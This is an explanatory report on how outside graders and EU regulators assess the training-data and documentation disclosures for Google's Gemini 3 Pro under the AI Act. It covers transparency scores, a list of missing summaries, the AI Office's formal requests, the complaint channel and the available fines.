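The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades the training-content summaries that the AI Act requires. By early December 2026, AIAL had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, including Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. It gives each summary separate grades for transparency (how completely and clearly the provider gives the required information) and usefulness (whether people such as copyright holders can act on that information).

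The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* splits the Commission's template into 242 questions. One is whether the provider gives contact details, and another is whether each model name refers to one specific model. The researchers weighted each question from 1 to 25, based on how much they thought a missing answer would matter. A summary's score is the share of the available points it earns. If a section had only two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a provider that answered only the second would score 4%.

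The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives Gemini 3 Pro 60% for transparency, the lowest mark that earns a C+ ("adequate"), and 53% for usefulness, a C ("marginal"). The table uses figures from the overview to compare Google with other developers. The last column covers only the section where providers should list the large public datasets they used.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Public datasets (transparency / usefulness) |
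|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | 97% (A+) | 97% (A+) | 100% / 100% |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 90% (A) | 97% (A+) | 100% / 100% |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | 75% (B) | 73% (C+) | 69% / 100% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 71% (C+) | 62% (C+) | 51% / 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 66% (C+) | 47% (D+) | 46% / 7% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | Google | 60% (C+) | 53% (C) | 6% / 0% |
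| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58% (C) | 49% (D+) | 41% / 44% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 57% (C) | 51% (C) | 7% / 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 54% (C) | 58% (C) | 47% / 44% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 53% (C) | 48% (D+) | 32% / 44% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 32% (D) | 24% (F) | 3% / 0% |

Google scored worst by far on the public datasets section, where it described sectors instead of naming any dataset. Of the 64 summaries, only Phi-4's scored lower for transparency in that section. Google did much better on data processing, scoring 90% for transparency and 67% for usefulness.

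The small developers at the top probably have few private or user data sources to describe, which makes their task easier. The lab marks the usefulness of their answers on both as not applicable. Google has more to protect, including licensing deals and users' conversations, but that doesn't explain its score on public datasets, which anyone can download. NVIDIA and Amazon also have commercial secrets, and both did far better on that section. Blankvoort and colleagues, who developed the grading method, argued in March that well-funded labs should certainly be able to produce a proper summary.

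Some of Google's omissions are common to the whole industry. In August, AIAL reported that no provider had said which websites it crawls, although the template asks for this. Most said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but did not say which version. Google disclosed more about its crawlers than some competitors. It links to a list of them, while Mistral did not identify its own, making them harder for website owners to block.

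Small differences between the grades mean little. AIAL gives Google's Gemma 4 summary 59.54% and a C for transparency on the model's page, but 61% and a C+ in its overview, and the scoring weights reflect the researchers' own judgement. The wide gap between Google's 6% and OpenAI's 46% on public datasets is much harder to dismiss.

The grades also don't measure whether a summary is true. The researchers assume an answer is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it, so they would not notice if a provider left out a data source. They consider low-quality summaries likely to breach the Act, but that is their own reading of the law, and the AI Office has not adopted their scale.

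### The list of missing summaries

AIAL also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. Fourteen are Google's, more than any other company's, and 11 of those have Gemini in their name. The lab calls this analysis preliminary, and at least one of the 11, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is a mistake, because Google names it in its summary as a member of the Gemini 3 Pro family. The lab probably overlooked it, since it doesn't list Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google names in the same sentence.

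The other ten are harder to judge:

- Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash may belong to the same family, since Google's list of members is open-ended.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash Image may not need a summary until August 2027, if Google built it on a 2.5 model that was already on the market when the duties began.
- Gemini Omni and four robotics models are the likeliest gaps, because neither their names nor Google's summary connects them to the Gemini 3 Pro family. Even so, Google may have built some of them on a model that the summary covers or that has the later deadline.

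The lab may also be counting models more strictly than the law requires. Its August post discussed two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, only one of which had a summary. The lab accepted that one summary might in theory be enough if one version was the base for the other, but said it aimed to treat such advanced models as separate in future assessments. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such versions would count as one model.

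*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports finding only five summaries up to 12 January 2026, after a search it calls exhaustive. The researchers describe finding the documents as the hardest part of their work. Providers have no common place to publish summaries, so one that the researchers couldn't find may still exist.

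The lab's broader objection is that Google uses one document for a whole model family even when the models and their training differ significantly, which makes it hard to tell what data went into which model. A photographer who suspects that Google trained an image model on her work, for example, can't tell from the summary whether that model's data differed from Gemini 3 Pro's. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and the lab says these often reveal important differences, such as when each model reached the market.

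The lab's own scores partly support this objection. Google's two summaries scored 54% for usefulness on general information, which includes model names. That was the lowest score of all 64 summaries, most of which scored 90% or more. Google probably lost some of the missing points because it named a model family instead of a single model.

Separate documents don't guarantee better information about the data, though. Anthropic's summaries for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 received identical scores in every section. The lab's complaint is strongest where Google used new data for a later model, and Google's answer on synthetic data suggests it may have done so.

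### Other reviews of Google's documents

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers zero or one on each of many indicators. The December 2025 edition appeared shortly after Gemini 3 Pro, but Google's answers refer to the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model has a later compliance deadline, so a low score would not show a breach.

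In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google earned 5 of the first 20 points, all of which concern training data. It received them for:

- explaining how websites can opt out of crawling for AI training
- telling users how it uses their data
- naming the model families that generated synthetic data
- giving the purpose of that synthetic data
- giving the purpose of its data filtering

Google received no credit for the names of its public datasets, the companies that license data to it, the amount of data or the mix of languages.

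Some of these zeros are for information that the Code doesn't require Google to publish. For instance, when Stanford asked how much training data Google used, Google replied, "We do not disclose this." The Transparency chapter only requires Google to give that figure to the authorities. One zero also looks out of date. Google got no point for its methods of acquiring data because it gave only examples, but the Gemini 3 Pro model card lists six kinds of source and would have a better chance of earning the point.

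The index is more useful on why Google withholds details. Google told Stanford that detailed reporting on datasets could help attackers extract private information or poison the data, which means planting material that makes a model misbehave. That is a reasonable argument against publishing exact filtering rules or the addresses of small, obscure sources. It is less convincing for the names of large public datasets, since many attackers would already guess that a developer uses Common Crawl. The Act requires a summary of the training data even if the provider thinks publishing one is unwise.

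*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed documentation for five leading models and described Gemini 3's sections on training data and architecture as detailed. In the same month, Open Future called Google's description of the training data very brief. Both judgements are fair, because the study compared Gemini 3's documentation with other companies' documentation, while Open Future compared it with what the Act requires.

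Mamirov and his colleagues also built an automated system that scores public documentation. It searches the web for each topic, and three language models then vote on whether the information is detailed, superficial or absent. It scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. But its scoring scale is a poor test of the Transparency chapter. The scale draws on Annex IV of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, and it gives 45% of the points to safety evaluations and critical risks. The Code's form doesn't ask for test results, so a developer could complete it perfectly and still score badly.

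*MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public bodies, evaluates 39 models for use in public administration (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for Bundesdruckerei, the German state's printing company. They score providers' transparency as well as the models' energy use and tendency to make things up. They cite Article 53 as one reason documentation matters to public buyers, but they use their own set of questions. No published study appears to have scored a Gemini model against the items in the Code's form.

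Outside studies have to rely on public documents, but Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that providers will meet most of the Act's requirements through internal and confidential records. Google may have recorded a parameter count that reviewers cannot find, and it could have gaps in its internal files even if it publishes an excellent model card.

### From dialogues to formal requests

The AI Office is in a better position to check. In the year before it gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, it relied mainly on "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges in which it assesses a provider's compliance and clarifies open questions. According to Wilson Sonsini, the office describes these as its preferred first tool and says they may intensify now that it has formal powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, says the approach that year was very cooperative.

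The dialogues are private, so the public doesn't know whether the AI Office has discussed Gemini's documentation with Google or asked for changes. The lack of a formal request is also hard to interpret, because a company may have already satisfied the office informally, or the office may not have looked at its documents yet.

The AI Office can now demand documents, access models for testing, and require providers to correct problems. In serious cases, it can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Shortly before these powers took effect, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office was likely to begin with priorities such as safety and security. Model documentation was therefore unlikely to come first.

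The Commission sent its first formal requests to AI developers on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In one set, on safety and security, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

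The other set of questions went to more than 30 companies and covered how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. She said the security request did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Euractiv asked Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, but none replied immediately. Neither Google nor the Commission appears to have since confirmed that Google received a request.

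Google's record doesn't show whether it received a request. Google had published the Gemini summary more than seven weeks before the requests went out, so it was not among the companies that had published nothing. But it could still have received the copyright request if the Commission thought other Google models lacked summaries, or if Google had left informal questions unanswered.

It is also unclear whether the AI Office has asked any company for its Model Documentation. Euractiv mentions only requests about security and copyright. Mätzler says the requests show that the office expects providers to have drafted the necessary documentation by now, which suggests its interest goes beyond those two topics. If the office has asked Google for the completed form, or for the same information in another format, it can check items that outside reviewers can't see, such as the exact training computation.

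The AI Office has since turned to specific incidents. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. If the office is short of staff, checking Gemini's documentation could take a while.

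### Complaints and fines

On 31 July 2026, the European Commission opened a channel for downstream providers, such as companies that build on Gemini, to complain that a model's provider has broken the Act's rules, including those on technical documentation and information for customers. To complain, a company emails the AI Office a signed form, completed in any official EU language, with any supporting evidence. It must also explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider.

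The Commission describes the complaint channel as open to providers of AI systems built on a general-purpose model, which could exclude some of the companies the Code is meant to help. A firm still deciding whether to use Gemini may therefore be unable to complain if Google refuses to give it the information it is owed. Publishers and artists can't use the channel unless they also build AI systems, although the training-content summary exists largely for their benefit.

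A company that depends on Gemini may also be reluctant to complain about Google, because it has to identify itself to the Commission. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but the details of the case might let Google guess who complained. Anonymous reports are possible only through a separate whistleblower tool, which is open to people with a professional connection to a provider or to a company that uses its AI.

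The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google, the 3% limit applies because its turnover exceeds €500 million. According to Euractiv, if a company didn't respond to a formal request, the Commission would send a second one and could fine the company if it ignored that too.

By early December 2026, no complaint, finding or fine concerning Gemini's documentation had become public. This is only weak evidence that the documentation is complete, because the Commission keeps complaints confidential and had held its enforcement powers for only four months.
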